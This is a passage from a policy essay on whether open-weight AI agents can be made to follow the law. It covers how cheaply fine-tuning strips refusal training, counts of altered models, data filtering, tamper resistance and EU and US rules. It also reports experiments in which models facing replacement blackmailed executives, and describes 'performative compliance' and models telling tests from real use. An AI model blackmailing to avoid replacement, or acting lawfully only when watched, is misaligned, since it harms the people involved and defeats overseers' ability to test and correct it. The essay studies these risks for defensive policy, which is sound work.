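However, the ID has to match what is running. A tester can certify a set of weights, but the owner can then alter his copy and keep presenting the old credential. The tax office can't inspect his computer, so it has to rely on what the computer reports. One proposed solution is special chips that run only certified agents, but they have their own difficulties. A strict check would also shut out honest users whose fine-tuned models no longer matched the certified version.

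An agent can also avoid the question by posing as a person. In O'Keefe and colleagues' extortion story, the teenager never knew he was dealing with an agent, and no government or bank was involved. Refusal to deal protects offices that can insist on credentials, but it does very little for a teenager in a chat group.

### How many people use the model as it comes?

Refusal can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people want an agent's help with a fraud, and 70% of them use a model unaltered. If the model refuses all 7,000 and half of them give up, refusal has stopped 3,500 people. If only 20% use the model unaltered, it refuses 2,000 and stops 1,000. The benefit of refusal therefore depends heavily on how many people alter their models.

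The number stopped is N × u × r × g, where N is the number of would-be offenders, u is the share who use the model unaltered, r is the chance that it refuses them, and g is the share of those refused who give up. The example sets r at 1, which is generous. If one request in five is disguised well enough to get through, the totals fall to 2,800 and 800.

These quantities also affect one another. A stricter model may annoy so many people that altered versions become popular. Suppose its developer raises r from 0.8 to 1, and u falls from 70% to 50% as a result. The model then refuses every request it gets, but it stops 2,500 people instead of 2,800.

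Counting the offenders stopped can also overstate the harm prevented, because offenders who go to the trouble of altering a model may steal the most. Suppose 3,000 such offenders would take 100,000 each, and 7,000 who use the model unaltered would take 5,000 each, for a total of 335 million. If refusal stops 3,500 of the second group, it stops 35% of all offenders but prevents only 17.5 million of the losses, or about 5%. For crimes in which an amateur can do as much damage as a professional, such as threatening a teenager with fabricated images, the share of harm prevented would be closer to the share of offenders stopped.

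To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need to know what share of would-be offenders run unaltered models, how often those models refuse requests as offenders really phrase them, and what people do after a refusal. Refusal has not stopped the crime if someone rephrases the request, looks for an altered copy or writes the forged invoice himself. Researchers would also need to weigh the losses by type of offender and count the honest users whom the model refuses by mistake. A person who gives up leaves no victim and no police file, so g may be the hardest to measure.

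### An owner who can change everything

The obvious objection is that a developer has little reason to expect its rules to bind every agent running on machines that other people own. An owner can change the weights. Without changing them, the owner can still divide a crime into harmless-looking tasks, or connect the agent to a legal database doctored to make the crime appear lawful. An agent with web access can look up dangerous material that the developer kept out of the training data. It might also assemble a second agent from parts of other open-weight models, and that agent needn't inherit the first one's rules.

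The objection is convincing about a determined owner. The best reply is that refusal can still stop some other people. To use an altered model, a person has to know that such models exist, choose one, trust a stranger's file and get it working, and some people will drop out at each step. Hernandez Delgado observes that criminal law has the same sort of limit. Education encourages people to obey the law, but enforcement is designed on the assumption that some won't.

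This reply depends on the share of people who use the model unmodified, which can fall quickly. Once one person has altered a model and posted it, nobody else has to repeat the work. If the altered version becomes as easy to install as the original, most of the steps at which people might give up disappear. This is the best argument for a duty on those who distribute altered copies, including those who do it for free. The duty could make the copies less convenient, though it wouldn't eliminate them. In the example, raising the share of unmodified use from 20% to 70% stops 2,500 more people.

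Hernandez Delgado doubts that developers can make a model follow the law durably, even if nobody alters it. She fears "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests and stops when oversight weakens. A self-hosted agent usually has no outside oversight from the start.

Some of her evidence comes from 2025 experiments in which Anthropic placed 16 leading models in simulated companies and gave them harmless goals. When they faced replacement, or when their goals conflicted with the company's, every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. She also cites contrary evidence from a test of eight models with 322 requests for help in violating the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time, but the requests were blatant,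 and she considers the result encouraging but fragile. The company scenarios were also artificial, and the models are now old, so the experiments are better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they do.

Hernandez Delgado's criticism most weakens the case for refusal where owners have no wish to remove the safeguard, a case that the objection about owners does not affect. The blackmailing models were not working for criminals. They resembled the agent of the firm collecting its debts, and that firm may be relying on the safeguard. The problem also affects agent IDs, because a credential records only how an agent behaved when tested. She therefore wants tests that vary the setting, continue over many exchanges and count mistaken refusals, with new tests whenever the agent changes.

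She would add monitoring after deployment, limits on what the agent can do and the power to shut it down. All of these require access to the running agent. An honest firm that hosts its own agent can do much of this itself by keeping logs, restricting the agent's access to email and bank accounts, and switching it off when something looks wrong. The fraudster has the same access but no reason to impose these controls.

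One of her suggestions would stay in effect wherever a model's weights are copied. Developers could train the model on many examples of AI systems behaving lawfully, so that lawful conduct becomes part of its picture of itself and not just a rule it has learned. She acknowledges that nobody has meaningfully tested this for law-following. Even if it works, further training can still change the weights.

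## Does trained refusal survive once the weights are public?

Trained refusal doesn't survive in a copy whose owner wants to remove it, and removing it takes little data, time or money. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, using 2024 technology.

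The work also takes less skill than it used to. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says it was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. Now, he says, anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can run such a model.

Casper and colleagues conclude that with enough fine-tuning on enough data, people can undo any model's safeguards. At best, a practical defence can make this burdensome. It remains unclear how burdensome developers can make it, and for which crimes the burden would matter.

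Closed models share some of this weakness. Gomes points to an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2, which they could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Nobody inspects what a person does to a downloaded copy, whereas OpenAI could inspect customers' training examples and decline to serve the resulting model. However, Casper and colleagues count detecting disguised examples among the unsolved problems.

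### Knowing how and being willing

A model's capabilities are what it can produce, and its dispositions are what it tends to produce when asked. Refusal is a disposition, and a model that refuses to forge an invoice is normally capable of forging one.

The difference comes from the order of training. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and longest stage, from trillions of pieces of text, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training comes later, uses far less material, and makes refusal the more likely answer without removing the knowledge.

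Someone who wants a model to forge an invoice doesn't have to teach it anything about invoices. The model can already either refuse or comply, and further training only has to make complying more likely. Teaching it a laboratory procedure it has never seen is much harder, because somebody has to find the procedure, write it down correctly and put it into the training examples. The procedure may run to many pages, and a mistake on any of them can make it fail.

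After training, developers would most like to remove a model's dangerous knowledge and keep its willingness to refuse, but the knowledge tends to stay and the willingness to refuse is easy to change.

Sokhansanj gave 20 altered models requests for things like election disinformation, criminal instruction and help with evading regulations. They complied with 80.0% on average, against 19.2% for unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as ones with 70 billion. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, reports on a pilot counter-terrorism test built by Tech Against Terrorism. The pilot found almost no guardrails left in the altered open-weight models.

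The altered models in Sokhansanj's test still failed to comply with a fifth of the requests, so alteration isn't always complete. However, he generated the requests for the study, and an offender who gets a refusal from one altered model can try another.

### Losing refusal by accident

Refusal can also weaken unintentionally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets has eroded models' safety training. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with the developer Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open weights and no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

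The likely explanation, given above, is that fine-tuning for contracts or customer service rewards the model for helping with every request and never for declining. Any change this makes to the weights may weaken refusal as a side effect.

A firm may want its bill-collecting agent to refuse to send fake court orders. If the firm downloads a model that refuses reliably and then fine-tunes it on its own correspondence, the resulting agent may no longer refuse, and the firm won't find out unless it tests the agent again.

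A separate filter is more useful here than against a fraudster. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the filter, and the bill-collecting firm doesn't want to switch it off. Casper and colleagues note that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have each published filters alongside their open-weight models. Tse and colleagues think such filters help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated offenders.

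### How many altered models are there?

Published counts run from about 6,000 to about 12,000, and they differ mostly because they count different things.

NPR reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered by one particular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The figure leaves out models altered in other ways. NPR does not attribute it to NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, but credits the centre with finding that models altered by this method outnumber the rest on the site. NCITE (2026) took such models to Capitol Hill in April 2026 and showed members of Congress how people can exploit them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a number similar to NPR's for July 2026, based on three labels that uploaders use.

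Larger counts come from wider searches. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used a keyword list that included "roleplay", which many people put on models unrelated to crime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started from a small set of known cases and used links between models and datasets to infer which other models lacked safeguards. The most detailed count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates.

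| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| NPR, May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models on Hugging Face altered by one method |
| Stokel-Walker, for July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models on Hugging Face carrying any of three labels for missing safeguards |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, October 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories found by keyword |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, August 2025 | Over 11,000 | Models inferred from their links to known cases |
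| 10a Labs, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360 | Repositories, including 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies |

A repository is a page from which people download a set of files. The same altered model can appear in several repositories, in versions compressed for different computers. The 12,360 repositories 10a Labs found include 3,471 original altered models, with an average of 2.4 compressed versions of each. Many of the originals must be alterations of the same few popular models. The remaining 725 repositories hold either blends of several models or datasets for removing safeguards.

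These numbers are all small for Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. They also don't show how many people use the altered models, since one person may download the same file many times. Sokhansanj found that the 20 most popular providers of altered models accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. An offender needs only one altered model that works, so it hardly matters to him whether there are 3,000 or 12,000.

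The rate of production is better evidence of how easy alteration has become. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025, when someone published a program that automates the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. Repackaged copies also remain available if the site deletes the original.

Using an altered model still took some effort, at least in late 2025. Sokhansanj checked 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models through one account, and found only one altered in this way. Most people who wanted an altered model had to install it on their own or a rented machine. That is an obstacle for some would-be offenders, but a small one, since more than half of the altered models he identified came in a format meant for ordinary home computers.

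### Filtering the training data

Because knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, some developers try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Before training, a program filters out documents on topics such as biological weapons. If the filter works, a person who removes the model's refusals gets a model that complies but lacks the information to answer.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of their models' training data. Casper and colleagues, whose review O'Brien helped to write, report that the filter worked in several stages and needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on the missing subject, and the filtering remained effective for thousands of steps. Each step adjusts the weights once,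 after the model has processed a batch of examples. Attacks of this kind overcome ordinary safety training within dozens of steps.

More than a year later, Tse and colleagues still consider filtering one of the most durable defences available. They report that filtered models resist hostile fine-tuning far better than models whose developers tried to repair them after training, and that filtering didn't make the models worse at unrelated tasks.

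Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, however, found that a version of filtering did not work when they applied it to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter, but nobody can check this properly because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. The documentation for only six of the ten most downloaded model families of 2025 mentioned safety-related data selection, in some cases in three sentences or fewer.

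Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. A model without knowledge of biological threats answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An agent without that knowledge may do worse if it has to find the paper itself, since human novices search for technical answers less effectively than experts do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

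Casper and colleagues estimate that the thousands of training steps needed to put the knowledge back may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle, if there is one, is finding good text on the missing subject to train on, and they say it is unclear how much that would slow anyone down. It would presumably slow a lone amateur more than a trained biologist, who already knows where to look and may not need the model.

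Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics, perhaps because a model can infer these from related material.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make the safeguard harder to remove. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training, checks how far it gets, and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would get less far. According to Tse and colleagues, the aim is to make removing the safeguard take an effort closer to training a model from scratch than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

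The results fall well short of that. Papers that propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last for several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so the difference in units may explain part of the gap. But the independent attackers also broke defences in ways that the original tests had missed.

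One reason is that developers train against a narrow set of attacks and then test against similar ones. A defence that withstands those attacks can fail when an attacker changes the settings slightly or uses a method other than fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can lead reviewers to overestimate how durable a safeguard is. Someone comparing models should give little weight to a developer's own figure for tamper resistance until outsiders have tried to break the safeguard.

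Defences that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Honest users would get worse results in everyday use, and could choose a rival model without the defence. That may be why the documentation for the ten most downloaded model families of 2025 did not mention tamper-resistant training.

Unlearning is a related technique meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. Tse and colleagues report that it has tended to hide the knowledge instead, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading versions of it. In newer work, researchers try to gather selected abilities into a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can leave that part out of the public release. They have shown this only at small scale.

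Official and expert assessments have changed little. In late 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called technical safeguards for open-weight models immature. Tse and colleagues report that Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 edition, consider tamper-resistant training promising but so far hard to achieve robustly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, lists greater tamper resistance as a goal. Casper and colleagues suggest improvements such as training against more varied attacks and starting earlier, but they acknowledge that training applied to a finished model may never be able to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply.

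Suppose someone found a much better defence that raised the cost of removing refusal from $20 to $20,000. Hardly any individual fraudster would pay that, but one person or group could pay it and post the altered model. If 10,000 people then downloaded it, the cost would be $2 each. The cost of removing refusal is therefore a better guide to how many people can remove it than to how many can use the result. A high cost would still delay the appearance of altered copies after a release, and it would protect models that too few people care to alter.

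### Testing for the worst case

A developer that can't make refusal last can still test, before release, what people could do with the model once refusal is gone. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. In July 2025 it postponed the release for further safety tests, and Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse, then compared it with existing open and closed models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI concluded the danger was not "substantially" greater than that from other models and released gpt-oss. By the time they wrote, people had posted hundreds of altered versions.

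The test was sensible but rare. Casper and colleagues reviewed the leading open-weight models and found that only the developer of gpt-oss had reported such a test before release. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published models of similar ability without comparable testing. Tse and colleagues propose making worst-case testing a necessary step. Under their scheme, a developer should release weights without restriction only if the risk is acceptable for both the original model and the versions other people are likely to make from it.

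This kind of test starts from the assumption that refusal will fail and estimates how bad the consequences would be, so it doesn't measure how durable refusal is. It is a safeguard on the decision to publish the weights, and has no effect on what anyone does with them afterward.

Testing before release can also miss risks. OpenAI's researchers could only use the techniques of 2025, but people will still have the weights when better techniques exist. Casper and colleagues note that small amounts of fine-tuning and longer reasoning have raised some models well above their advertised abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a developer may not see a dangerous ability before release.

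Özcan and colleagues also object that the standard moves. If a developer asks only whether its model is much more harmful than what is already available, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose every release adds 10% to the harm that an altered model could do, and each developer regards 10% as insubstantial. After ten releases, the potential harm is about 2.6 times what it was, even though every developer has followed the rule. Bengio and colleagues also point out that small increases add up, and Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

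Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense when the harm is already easy to cause, because withholding a model protects nobody if people can get the same capabilities elsewhere. This is almost certainly true of invoice fraud. An altered copy of last year's model can already write a convincing invoice, so a worst-case test of this year's model would find at most a small increase in risk, and no plausible test of this sort would stop a release because of fraud.

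### Crimes that need no special knowledge

Filtering is the most promising of these defences, and it does almost nothing for law-following AI outside a few specialised crimes.

A developer can't withhold the skills needed for fraud, extortion or harassment without withholding most of what customers want. To commit invoice fraud, an agent needs to know what invoices look like, how companies approve payments, how to write a polite email and how to answer an awkward question from a clerk. A model without this knowledge would be no use to an accounts department. To extort money from a teenager, an agent has to search for information about a person and write a frightening message, and harassment requires even less.

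To follow the law, an agent must treat two uses of the same skill differently. It should send an invoice for goods that arrived and refuse to send one for goods that don't exist. Only a disposition to refuse the unlawful use can separate the two, because a gap in the model's knowledge removes the skill for both.

Breaking into computers falls in between. The knowledge is specialised, but defenders need most of it too, and Casper and colleagues list it as a case where nobody knows whether filtering can separate the harmful part. When Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, most of the ability remained. Many intrusions don't need such skill, since they begin with a stolen password or an employee who clicks on a link.

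A developer might also try to instil the disposition itself through the choice of training data, which would be close to Hernandez Delgado's idea of training on many examples of lawful conduct. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering aimed at simple tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, has not produced safeguards that last through later fine-tuning. But Tse and colleagues, in their framework, cite one of the same studies, by Maini and colleagues, as evidence that filtered models resist hostile fine-tuning. Adding lawful examples is also different from removing harmful ones. The question remains open, but nothing so far suggests that removing a disposition learned early is as hard as restoring a missing body of knowledge.

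So the defences work best where a crime depends on rare knowledge, as with biological weapons, and worst against the most common crimes. Filtering has succeeded on a different problem from the one that advocates of law-following agents need to solve.

### What is left, and what alteration costs

Refusal survives in unaltered copies. Unmodified models in Sokhansanj's test met 19.2% of unsafe requests. They failed to meet about 81%, close to the four in five assumed in the earlier calculation of how many would-be fraudsters refusal stops. The share is probably lower in practice, because offenders often disguise what they want. The test did not measure the other two quantities in that calculation, the share of offenders who use unaltered copies and the share who give up.

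Sokhansanj cites earlier studies in which removing safeguards did little damage to a model's performance on general tasks. These results suggest that concern about performance gives people little further reason to leave refusal in place. Compressing a model to fit on a home computer can make it less accurate, but that loss affects altered and unaltered copies alike.

Small size may be a bigger drawback. In 10a Labs' collection, 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop or a good graphics card. Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least 350 times as large. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning or even running the largest models takes substantial computing and expertise, so the danger of someone altering them comes mainly from well-funded groups. An amateur who wants a model that never refuses may therefore have to accept a much less able one, or pay somebody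 who runs a large one. How much this limits him depends on the crime. A small model can write threatening messages, but it is less likely to keep a complicated fraud going for weeks.

This cost will probably shrink as small models improve. Meanwhile, Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous ability more when the model is larger. A developer that publishes a larger model therefore relies more on refusal, which is in principle no harder to remove than in a smaller one.

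### What would show that refusal lasts?

The existing evidence could turn out to be a poor guide to future models, so it helps to say what result would overturn it.

To show that trained refusal survives release, outside teams would have to attack a published model with full access to its weights and any method they choose. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning would be far too weak a test. A budget of $100,000 and a few months would be more convincing, since a successful fraud ring could spend that much. The teams should test requests for ordinary crimes, such as forged invoices and blackmail, because success in biology wouldn't carry over to them. They should also give the model long agentic tasks whose criminal purpose becomes clear only partway through.

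Refusal would count as durable if the attacked model still refused nearly as often as it did on release, or if attackers could remove refusal only by ruining the model for useful work. It would be nearly as good if removing refusal cost about as much as training a similar model from scratch, because attackers who could afford that could train their own model instead.

A separate test should cover honest users. Businesses would fine-tune the model in the usual ways for contracts, customer service or debt collection, and testers would check its refusals before and after. A drop of a few percentage points would be tolerable. This test is much easier to pass because nobody is trying to remove the refusals, but passing it would still help firms that want their agents to stay within the law.

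Even a model that passed both would not keep agents away from a determined fraudster, because he will choose whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to alter. Even if every developer adopted durable refusal tomorrow, he could still use altered copies of the models that are public today, and those may be good enough for invoice fraud for years.

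## Do controls on customers, chips and hosts reach self-hosted and offshore agents?

Altered copies of today's models will stay in circulation, so stopping the agents that run on them requires controls outside the model. These controls work through someone the agent depends on, such as a developer, a cloud company or a chip maker. An agent that runs a small model on its owner's computer depends on few such parties, and an offshore agent may depend on parties that no cooperative government can compel.

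This table sets the main controls against the six deployment arrangements.

| Control | Arrangements it can reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | All six, through whatever the developer builds into the weights | Later alterations, and models already public |
| Customer checks by model services | The developer's own service, and open-weight models served by other companies | Anyone who runs his own copy |
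| Customer checks by cloud companies | Rented machines | The user's own hardware, and hosts that don't check |
| Chip export rules | Hosts and users in restricted countries, if they need powerful chips | Small models, and chips already in the country |
| On-chip mechanisms | Potentially any arrangement that uses new chips | Chips already sold |
| Takedown by hosts | Served models and rented machines, including hijacked ones | The user's own hardware, and hosts that ignore complaints |
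| Sanctions | Uncooperative hosts, through their suppliers and customers | Hosts that reopen under another name |

### Whom the EU AI Act binds

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties for AI models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) counts uploading a model to a public site for download as placing it on the market, so the provider is the developer who uploads it, not the site. Developers outside the EU have the same duties, so Moonshot is answerable in Europe for Kimi even though it is based in Beijing and gives the weights away.

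According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. They don't have to write technical documentation for authorities, provide documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Not every open-weight model qualifies for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying, and the Commission lists separate commercial licences among the terms that disqualify a model. Moonshot requires large firms to sign an agreement before selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that model probably doesn't qualify.

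This paperwork has little to do with crime. The more relevant duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Publishing the weights doesn't exempt these models from any of the Act's requirements. Their providers must test them (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2, 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

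A developer can't avoid the systemic-risk category by citing refusal training, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of what the provider is required to do, not as proof that the risk is absent. That seems right for open-weight models, since other people can remove the safeguards.

It's less clear that ordinary fraud counts as a systemic risk. The Act's definition covers harm that can spread at scale and affect things like public health, security or society as a whole. One forged invoice doesn't meet it, though a model that made invoice fraud easy for thousands of people might. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the risk came from the abilities of the most advanced models, when last year's models can already write invoices.

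### A third of the original training

Someone who retrains a model to stop refusing could in principle become its new provider. The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. A modified model usually has as many parameters as the original, so whoever modifies it reaches the threshold by training on about a third as much text as the original developer used. If the developer used 15 trillion words, the threshold is 5 trillion. Someone who removes the refusals with 100 examples of 500 words each uses 50,000 words, a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Running through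 those examples 100 times would still reach only a millionth of it.

Stripping out refusals uses almost no computing, so the working test misses the modification that matters most here. The principle behind the test might still cover it, because removing refusals could significantly change a model's systemic risk. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, accepts that few modifications currently reach it, and says its approach may change. It also says the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A stricter reading therefore looks possible without new legislation, at least for altered versions of the largest models.

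It would have limits, though. The Act's definition of making a model available requires supplying it as part of a commercial activity, even when the model is free. A company that gives away an altered model to attract customers would probably be covered. A hobbyist who posts one for fun might not be, and a pseudonymous uploader would be hard to find whether or not the Act applied.

The Commission's reasoning may matter more for the original developer. The Commission defends the threshold partly by arguing that developers can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk, which suggests that they can foresee the effects of small ones. It is well known that people strip refusals from open-weight models, so a provider assessing systemic risk arguably has to assess the stripped version too. That would come close to requiring the worst-case test that OpenAI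 ran on gpt-oss, although the guidelines don't state this duty explicitly.

### The person with a copy at home

Someone who runs a downloaded model only for himself is not placing it on the market in any ordinary sense. He could still be a "deployer", the EU AI Act's term for a person or organisation using an AI system under their own authority. But the Act's *Article 2* exempts individuals who use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity" from deployers' obligations, so a hobbyist who runs an altered model to write violent stories has none.

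The invoice fraudster's use of AI is hard to describe as purely personal and non-professional, because he steals money for a living. Moving abroad doesn't necessarily take him outside the Act. It also covers deployers in other countries when their AI system's output is used in the EU, as when a forged invoice arrives at a company in Lyon.

However, most of a deployer's duties concern either high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, or the labelling of fabricated images. The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. The prohibitions are the most likely to apply, because they ban deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, and ban exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age. A regulator could perhaps apply one of these to the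 blackmail of a teenager. But blackmail is already a serious crime, and the police would have to find the blackmailer before anyone could fine him.

American state laws more clearly exclude home users. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", people or companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish information about each new model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

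Releasing weights counts as deployment under this law, because the definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. But a person who fine-tunes the released model doesn't become a frontier developer. Whether a model is a frontier model depends on the computing used for both the original and the fine-tuning, but a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves.

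The harms in the California law are also far larger than those of ordinary crime. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Theft and extortion by an AI model count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. At $50,000 per invoice fraud, it would take 20,000 frauds to reach $1 billion, and someone would have to argue that they were all one incident.

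California's legislators acknowledged part of this gap in their findings, which say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law. Those are the models people are most likely to run at home.

New York and Illinois have taken a similar approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws are about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained such a model, so a person who only runs a copy on a computer in Brooklyn isn't one, even though that copy could be described as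 "operating" in the state.

Congress had not overridden these laws by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts had come from the executive branch, and that a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas. The bill would still let states regulate users. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors included tougher criminal penalties for AI-assisted fraud, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That draft is the only measure here aimed at someone like the fraudster, but tougher penalties wouldn't make him easier to catch.

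So a person who runs or alters a copy at home for his own lawful purposes has no duty under any of these laws. If he uses it to commit a crime, he can be prosecuted only under ordinary criminal law.

Offenders can also exploit differences between countries. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, worries about "safety arbitrage", in which offenders look for the least restrictive system in either the United States or China. He proposes that the two governments agree on common guidelines for deploying models. These would be useful for hosted services and perhaps for future releases, but they would not affect the copies people already have.

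### Customer checks

Model services and cloud companies can check who their customers are. These checks help mainly by giving investigators a name or a payment record, but those may belong to someone else if the offender used stolen identity documents.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. The agency compared these to the "know your customer" rules that other industries already follow. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that providers would have to verify foreign customers' identities and determine whether foreign entities were using American data centres to train AI models.

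The proposal has apparently never become law. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of its legal bases, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That didn't necessarily end the proposal, because it also rested on a 2021 order about malicious cyber activity. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

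Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have reached only part of one deployment arrangement. A foreign fraudster who rented an American machine would have had to identify himself, but this rule would not have required the same of an American. The part about training was aimed at large models under development, so it would not have covered someone who runs a finished model or spends a few minutes removing its refusals.

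When someone runs a model on their own computer, there is no customer to check. The nearest substitute is a check when they download the weights. The European Commission accepts that a developer can verify users for safety reasons and still qualify for the open-source exemption in EU rules, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly. But to qualify, the developer must also let everyone who downloads the model pass it on, so the first person to pass the check can post a copy on a site that has no check. Under a more restrictive licence, posting that copy would be a breach of contract, but this is unlikely to deter someone planning a fraud.

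Governments could instead check who buys the computer. Whether that is practical depends on how unusual the computer has to be.

### How much memory does a model need?

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the computer's fast memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often release weights at 8 or 16 bits, and users compress them to 4 bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB.

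| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mid-sized model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 30 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 1.05 TB |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 1.1 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 2.8 TB |

These figures leave out the working memory a model uses to keep track of the text it has read and written. This memory may add many gigabytes when an agent works on a long task.

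A good gaming graphics card has 24 or 32 GB of memory, so the 30-billion-parameter model fits easily on one. Nobody can sensibly license everyone who buys a gaming computer, or pick out the few who want one for fraud. The large models need much more memory. Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips have about 288 GB each, so four hold 1,152 GB, which is just enough for Ergo at 8 bits and matches Amazon's stated minimum of four. Kimi K3 would need at least five, even at 4 bits. Few individuals own this kind of hardware, so most people who want to use such a model have to rent it.

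An operator who rents hardware depends on a cloud company, which has payment records and can switch the machine off. Data-centre chips are expensive, and only a few companies sell them. Checks on customers and hardware can therefore be applied to operators of the biggest models.

I would not put too much weight on this, because there are ways around it.

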